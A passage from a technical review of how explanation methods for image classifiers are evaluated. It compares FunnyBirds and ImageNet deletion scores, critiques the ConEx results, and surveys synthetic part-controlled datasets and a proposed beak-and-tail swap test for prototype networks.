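| Explanation (ResNet-50 unless named) | FunnyBirds SD | ImageNet, scale of SD | ImageNet, incremental deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, blank start | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise start | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| B-cos network | 0.69 | 0.66 | – |
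| BagNet | 0.76 | 0.90 | – |

Overall scores are surprisingly similar in both cases. Post-hoc methods on ResNet-50 do somewhat better than guessing, and the two built-in explanations score higher. BagNet's much higher score on photographs fits the explanation above for its imperfect SD. A deleted patch of a photograph always becomes the same flat colour, so what remains after each deletion is roughly equal, and the drops follow the order of the patch scores. BagNet's more accurate explanations come with lower classification accuracy, at 68.4% on ImageNet compared with 76.9% for the ResNet-50.

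Averaging attributions over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, lowers the score of Integrated Gradients on both the rendered birds and the photographs. Ignoring the sign of the attributions also lowers its score on both datasets.

The comparison between networks transfers less well to ImageNet. VGG16 scores better than ResNet-50 on both datasets. But Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE all have a higher SD on the vision transformer than on ResNet-50 on FunnyBirds, while the transformer does worse on ImageNet. Someone who uses FunnyBirds to choose a network for its explainability could therefore make the wrong choice for photographs. The order of the methods is also uncertain, because many of the gaps on FunnyBirds are no larger than the changes in SD from retraining or using a larger test set. Integrated Gradients leads Grad-CAM by only about 0.03.

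The kind of test seems to affect the methods' ranking more than the kind of image does. Across the 19 post-hoc methods and variants, the rank correlation between FunnyBirds and single deletion on ImageNet is about 0.67, compared with about 0.37 between single and incremental deletion, both on ImageNet. The additional training explains little of the disagreement between the two deletion tests, because single deletion ranks the methods in nearly the same order with or without it (a correlation of 0.89).

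Much of the difference probably arises because the attribution map describes the complete image, while incremental deletion has removed most of that image by the end of the test. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated the map after every deletion, signed Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient rose from near the bottom to become the best methods. A low score on incremental deletion can therefore mean that a map no longer fits a heavily altered image, even if it was accurate for the original.

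No part-prototype classifier took part in the ImageNet benchmark, so it is unknown whether ProtoPNet's good ranking of parts would survive on photographs.

### ConEx and the choice of competitors

Recent papers have begun to report FunnyBirds results alongside pixel tests. Elisha and colleagues report both for ConEx, a post-hoc method that explains a prediction through named concepts such as "yellow beak". A language model proposes the concepts, and a segmentation program finds them in images. ConEx then represents each concept as a direction in the network's feature space and combines the concept's locations with a map of what mattered for the class.

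The insertion test in the table starts from an image with its content removed and restores pixels in order of importance. A higher score means the class becomes recognisable sooner. Elisha and colleagues ran the test with a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds. The FunnyBirds scores in the first six rows are also theirs, and mX was calculated from those scores. The FunnyBirds scores for Integrated Gradients come from the 2023 study.

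| Method | Insertion | Completeness | SD | TS | mX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 58.1 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Score-CAM | 57.6 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Ablation-CAM | 56.8 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 55.7 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| RISE | 54.7 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients (2023) | 49.0 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

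The pixel test and FunnyBirds rank the methods in the first six rows in the same order, except that Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM swap places. Elisha and colleagues take this as further support for ConEx. But they ran FunnyBirds only on the methods that had done best in the pixel tests, apparently judged by insertion. Integrated Gradients came eighth out of nine on insertion, so they left it out, although it had the highest mX of any post-hoc method on ResNet-50 in 2023. Including it makes the agreement much weaker.

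Earlier results undermine the claim that ConEx achieves state-of-the-art performance on FunnyBirds. On the same ResNet-50, provided by Hesse and colleagues, Integrated Gradients had already scored higher on completeness, TS and mX. ConEx is ahead only on SD. Integrated Gradients' 0.03 lead in mX is uncertain, because Grad-CAM's TS is 0.68 in the ConEx study but was 0.78 in the earlier one, so the two evaluations must differ in some detail. Running Integrated Gradients in the ConEx setup would settle which method has the higher mX.

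ConEx also had help that the other methods did not. For FunnyBirds, Elisha and colleagues gave it the bird's five parts as its concepts, while Grad-CAM and the rest had to find the important regions unaided. ConEx even contains a small removal test of its own. It blanks out the region of each concept $k$ and weights the concept by the relative fall in the probability $p$ of the class:

$$w_k=\frac{p(x)-p(x\setminus k)}{p(x)}$$

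When the parts are used as concepts, this is close to the measurement SD uses as its reference, so an SD of 0.64 is lower than expected. One likely reason is that the formula uses probabilities, which barely change when a confident network's logit drops by a few points. The weights would then all be close to zero, and their order would depend on small differences or on the network's reaction to the blank area. Using logits instead would be a simple way to check this.

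## Other synthetic datasets with controlled parts and known class rules

In FunnyBirds, all five parts carry information about the class, and most birds remain identifiable after losing any one of them. So an experimenter can find out which parts a network uses, but not which ones it should have used. Some other synthetic datasets let the designer write the rule that links parts to classes. The designer can make one part decisive, make two parts interchangeable, or pair an irrelevant part with the decisive one during training. The experimenter can then use the rule to predict how the output should respond to each removal or swap.

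### Sun or dog

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) relabelled clip-art scenes of two children. One class contains scenes with a sun, a dog or both, and the other contains scenes with neither. A person would expect separate prototypes for the sun and the dog, but they argue that ProtoPNet or ProtoTree could learn a single prototype for both, especially if the model has few prototypes.

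ProtoPNet can learn nearly the same features for suns and dogs because part of its training objective pulls each image towards a prototype of its class. If the class has only one prototype, scenes with a sun and scenes with a dog both need a grid cell close to it, and the convolutional layers can achieve this by making the features of suns and dogs similar. With two or more prototypes, this pressure disappears because sun scenes and dog scenes can match different ones, but the objective still doesn't penalise similar features.

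This is a prediction, because Nauta and colleagues use the scenes only as an illustration and report no scores for them in the *PIP-Net* paper or its supplementary material. Their closest measurement is of purity (how often a prototype's strongest patches show the same part) on bird photographs. They see a link between fewer prototypes and lower purity. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes and a purity of 0.46 on test photographs, ProtoPShare has 400 and 0.43, and ProtoPool and ProtoTree have 202 each, with 0.36 and 0.14. The order fits the prediction, but the largest gap is between the two models with the same number of prototypes, so something else must also affect purity.

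PIP-Net's first stage of training, which uses no class labels, is meant to prevent merging. In the version with the best scores, purity rose from 0.60 to 0.93 after training on labels began. It should have fallen if labels were the main cause of merging, though some of the rise may have come from PIP-Net dropping prototypes it did not need. Merging can still occur with this method. *Personalized Interpretability* shows a PIP-Net prototype on bird photographs that responded to both heads and wings.

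Clip-art scenes would make a direct test easy, because an experimenter can remove the sun or the dog, or replace one with the other. The table gives invented similarities for the two possibilities.

| Scene | One merged prototype | Sun prototype | Dog prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dog only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sun and dog | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the sun with a dog leaves the class score at 5 in both models. The merge is visible only in the similarities of the individual prototypes. The merged prototype's box could also be accurate, marking the sun in one scene and the dog in the next. The user would then be told that a sun is similar to a dog, which is faithful to the network but explains very little.

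The class with neither object is also a problem because no part identifies it. *ProteinPNet* (2025), which applies part prototypes to tissue images, includes a test on synthetic images in which only one of two classes contains a defining pattern. For the other class, the model placed a prototype on white space. This may be the best available way to show that the pattern is missing, although a box on an empty area looks like a mistake.

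### Shapes that duplicate each other

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) ran a more informative test of ProtoPNet in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, training it and ProtoTree on two datasets of rendered scenes with 3D shapes. The simpler dataset has three classes with two shapes each, and no shape occurs in more than one class, so either shape is enough to identify the class.

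Sinhamahapatra and colleagues expected ProtoPNet's two prototypes for each class to represent one shape each, but the two were near duplicates. They explain that the network has no incentive to learn the second shape, which is redundant. If the network really ignores that shape, the explanation is right to omit it, even though it then leaves out half of what defines the class. Removing each shape in turn would show whether the network ignores the second one, but the researchers only inspected the patches, many of which covered pieces of more than one shape.

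In the other dataset, classes share some of their shapes:

| Class | Shapes | Shape found in no other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cube, sphere, cone | Cube |
| 1 | Sphere, cylinder, icosphere | Cylinder |
| 2 | Cone, torus, icosphere | Torus |

Here all of ProtoPNet's prototypes for one class lay on the background, yet the model had high test accuracy. This can happen even if the boxes are correct. Suppose the cube gives class 0 a score of 6, the cylinder gives class 1 a score of 6, and the background gives class 2 a score of 3 in every image. The network then chooses class 2 whenever it finds neither a cube nor a cylinder, and it is always right. ProtoTree explicitly used elimination to reach class 2, after finding no match for two prototypes, a sphere and part of an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Yet class 2 does contain an icosphere.

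Removing the torus would show whether the network predicts class 2 by default. If so, the class 2 logit would not change, but it would fall if the network was using the torus while displaying the background.

### Nodules with a conditional rule

*FunnyNodules* controls attributes rather than parts. Gallée and colleagues draw abstract grey nodules, loosely modelled on lung nodules in medical scans, and control six attributes of each nodule: roundness, spiculation (how spiky the outline is), edge sharpness, size, brightness and whether it has a textured area inside. The first five range from 1 to 5. A rule turns the attributes into a label from 1 to 5, which stands in for the nodule's malignancy.

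In one part of the rule, the effect of a nodule's shape depends on whether it has internal structure. Without internal structure, an oval nodule gets 2 points and a round one loses 2. With internal structure, the effect is reversed.

Gallée and colleagues trained two ordinary networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121), two prototype models (HierViT and Proto-Caps), and a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the attributes and then derives the label from them. For each attribute, the prototype models show a whole training image with a similar value, without a box marking the relevant region, so they are not part-prototype classifiers. No one has yet tested a ProtoPNet-style model on the nodules.

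For each model, the researchers report accuracy on the label and a "trust index":

$$TI = P-\frac{\bar A}{P}$$

Here $P$ is the accuracy for the label and $\bar A$ the average accuracy for the attributes. A value near zero is supposed to mean that the two are in balance, but the formula does not quite do this. If both accuracies are 0.8, the index is −0.2. It is more informative to solve for $\bar A$, as in this table:

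| Model | Label, 100 training images | Attributes, 100 | Label, 1,800 training images | Attributes, 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| HierViT | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Proto-Caps | 0.74 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With 100 images, the concept bottleneck model recognised the attributes about as well as ResNet-50 did but had not learned how they determine the label.

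Accuracy is measured leniently, because a prediction one step away from the right value counts as correct (except for internal structure). A stricter test changes one attribute and keeps everything else the same, including the random seed. When the researchers raised spiculation from 1 to 5, HierViT's predicted label rose by 1.63 on average, close to the 1.4 that the rule gives. But when they varied roundness, the models' predictions matched the rule only for nodules without internal structure. This failure wasn't visible in the near-perfect accuracies, probably in part because of the one-step tolerance.

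The displayed examples were less accurate than the predictions. Proto-Caps predicted the attributes almost perfectly, but the training image it showed for size was more than one step off in about 14% of cases. HierViT's image for edge sharpness was that far off in 12%. A user comparing the input nodule with the displayed one would therefore sometimes see a difference that the model had not detected. These errors rarely affected the decision, since calculating the label directly from the selected prototypes still gave accuracies of 0.98 and 0.99.

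Nodules are better suited to swaps than removals because, although spikes and internal structure can be deleted, every nodule has some size and some degree of roundness. The rule and the distribution of the attributes are adjustable, so a designer could also make two attributes agree. Bounding boxes would be of limited use because spiculation, roundness and edge sharpness all depend on the outline, and a box there cannot show which of them a prototype matched. HierViT's attention maps have the same problem. In the examples that Gallée and colleagues show, the maps highlight the outline in general and correspond poorly to the areas relevant to each attribute.

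### Robots with nine parts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts which named concepts, such as "pointy feet", are present in an image, and then predicts the class from those concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such models, built from drawings of two types of robot, Glorps and Drents.

Each robot has nine binary parts. Seven have two versions each, while the feet come in ten subtypes (five pointy, five flat) and the hands in six, which gives $2^7\times 10\times 6 = 7{,}680$ robots. The main rule adds up points:

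$$\begin{aligned}\text{score} ={}& 6\,(\text{closed mouth}+\text{round body}+\text{round head}+\text{antennae}+\text{triangular ears})\\ &+8\,(\text{pointy feet})-3\,(\text{knees})-2\,(\text{elbows})-16.5\end{aligned}$$

Each term written in words equals 1 if the robot has that feature and 0 if not. A positive score makes the robot a Glorp, apart from a little random noise when the score is close to zero. The robot's hands don't affect its class.

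Because the rule is known, it is possible to calculate how important each part ought to be without training a network. If all robots are equally common, changing a single part reverses the sign of the score this often:

| Part changed | Robots whose type changes |
|---|---|
| Feet (pointy to flat, or the reverse) | 47% |
| Mouth, body, head, antennae or ears | 28% each |
| Knees | 16% |
| Elbows | 16% |
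| Hands | 0% |

FunnyBirds has no equivalent of this table. Its reference for importance comes entirely from the network under test.

Skirzyński and colleagues deliberately left four of the ten foot subtypes out of the training images but included all ten in the test images. One version of the model had the concept "pointy feet". Another had a separate concept for each of the six subtypes seen in training, like a list someone might compile from the training images. The researchers then replaced every incorrect concept value with the true value from the dataset to see whether that would correct the predictions.

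With "pointy feet" on the list, the corrections raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, above the 88% of an ordinary network. With the six subtypes instead, accuracy reached only 85.7%. It was 77% on robots with unfamiliar feet, even after every concept was corrected, because all six foot concepts were marked "absent" and no other concept recorded that the feet were pointy. On real photographs, it would have been hard to tell whether the concepts, the labels or the model caused the errors.

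Another result shows more directly that an explanation can leave out information a model uses. When a separate AI model labelled the training concepts, replacing the bottleneck model's concept predictions with the true values reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own predictions to "present" or "absent" reduced accuracy by a similar amount, although it changed none of the model's stated answers. The decimals had contained extra information that the model used to classify. A prototype's box can mislead in the same way if the features behind it contain information from outside the box.

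The model could detect knees in these 32 × 32 pixel images no better than by guessing, so a designer might reasonably constrain it not to count knees against a Glorp. That constraint improved accuracy before any concepts were corrected, but it reduced the accuracy gain from correcting them from about 8 percentage points to 1 or 2, because the true rule does count knees.

The robot images meet most of the requirements of a part-removal test. Antennae, knees and elbows can be removed, the other parts can be swapped, and the designer sets how often each combination occurs, so any two parts can be made to vary together. Skirzyński and colleagues tested four kinds of concept bottleneck model and an ordinary network, but no part-prototype classifier. Testing one with a standard ResNet-50 would require rendering larger images, because the network reduces 32 × 32 pixels to a single grid cell and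 every box would cover the whole robot.

### Cues that agree only in training

None of these experiments tests whether a prototype display would reveal that a network relies on the wrong part. Testing this requires a dataset with a misleading cue that accompanies a class in training and can be separated from it afterwards. CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of rendered blocks, has such a cue. As *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes it, all the large cubes in one class are grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images.

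*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) trains ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, leaving 100 species unchanged and adding coloured squares to photographs of others. ProtoPNet learned prototypes that displayed the squares. In a user study, 31 people without special training removed an average of 81 such prototypes in about 34 minutes.

ProtoPNet picks up planted cues, and its display can expose them. But the researchers confirmed the problem by looking at the patches, and an orange square on a seabird is easy to see. A misleading tail would be harder to spot this way, because a tail is a plausible reason for assigning a bird to a class.

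### A worked design: the beak decides, the tail usually agrees

The FunnyBirds renderer could produce a harder test with two classes, A and B, each with its own beak. The beak alone would determine the label. In training, 95% of each class's birds would have that class's usual tail, and 5% would have the other class's. Eyes, feet and wings would be random.

A network that uses only the tail classifies 95% of the training birds correctly. If it assigns 95% probability to each prediction, its average training loss is 0.20, compared with 0.69 for guessing and 0 for a network that uses the beak. Using the tail alone therefore achieves 71% of the possible reduction in loss, and the tail may well be easier to see than the beak. An ordinary test set, in which the tail also matches the class for 95% of birds, would barely distinguish the two networks.

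The next table shows how removals and swaps would affect four simple ProtoPNets, starting from a complete bird with A's beak and tail. The values are the logit of A minus the logit of B, so a negative value means the network predicts B. In the "separate prototypes" network, a matching beak adds 5 to its class's logit and a matching tail adds 3. In the "merged prototype" network, each class has one prototype that matches its beak with a similarity of 8 and its tail with 3, and only the larger similarity counts.

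| Rendering | Beak only | Tail only | Separate prototypes | Merged prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bird | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Tail removed | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Beak removed | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B's tail instead | 8 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| B's beak instead | −8 | 3 | −2 | −5 |
| Both from B | −8 | −3 | −8 | −8 |

Removing the tail is enough to identify the tail-only network, but it doesn't distinguish the merged prototype from the beak-only network. Replacing the tail with B's tail distinguishes them, because the wrong tail is evidence for B.

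The four complete versions of each bird can be combined into one number per part. With $m_{AB}$ for the result with A's beak and B's tail, and so on,

$$E_{\text{beak}}=\frac{m_{AA}+m_{AB}-m_{BA}-m_{BB}}{4},\qquad E_{\text{tail}}=\frac{m_{AA}-m_{AB}+m_{BA}-m_{BB}}{4}$$

The beak and tail effects are 8 and 0 for the beak-only network, 0 and 3 for the tail-only network, 5 and 3 for the separate prototypes, and 6.5 and 1.5 for the merged prototype.

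A faithful display would follow these differences. The most revealing image is the bird with A's beak and B's tail:

| Network | Prediction | What a faithful display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Beak only | A | The beak, next to a training bird with A's beak |
| Tail only | B | The tail, next to a training bird with B's tail |
| Separate prototypes | A | The beak with 5 points for A, and the tail with 3 points for B |
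| Merged prototype | A | The beak with 8 points for A, and the tail with 3 points for B, possibly next to a picture of B's beak |

The display fails if it marks the beak for the tail-only network, even if the beak looks like a sensible choice. This could happen if the features at the beak's location carried information about the tail. Swapping the tail would then change a prototype's similarity even though its box does not overlap the tail.

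The FunnyBirds scheme for incomplete birds would determine the result in advance. A bird without a beak fits both classes, so the scheme would train the network to give each class a probability of 50% whatever the tail looked like, and so to ignore the tail. Removing the beak and tail only as a pair during training would avoid this, but it would make the single removals less familiar to the network.

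*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) reports that, in tasks with a misleading cue, projection tends to move prototypes towards the cue. The experimenter should therefore run the swaps before and after projection, and judge the display by the results after it, because the user gets the projected network.

With only two classes, the network could also recognise only A and choose B otherwise. B's prototypes might then lie on the background, as one class's prototypes did with the rendered shapes, and a faithful display would show them there. Adding a third class with its own beak and tail would make this less likely, though the results on the shapes show that it can still happen.

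Training two more networks would check the whole procedure. One would train on birds whose beaks determine the label and whose tails are random, and the other on birds with these roles reversed. If the swaps confirm that each network uses the intended part but the display marks the other one, the display is wrong.
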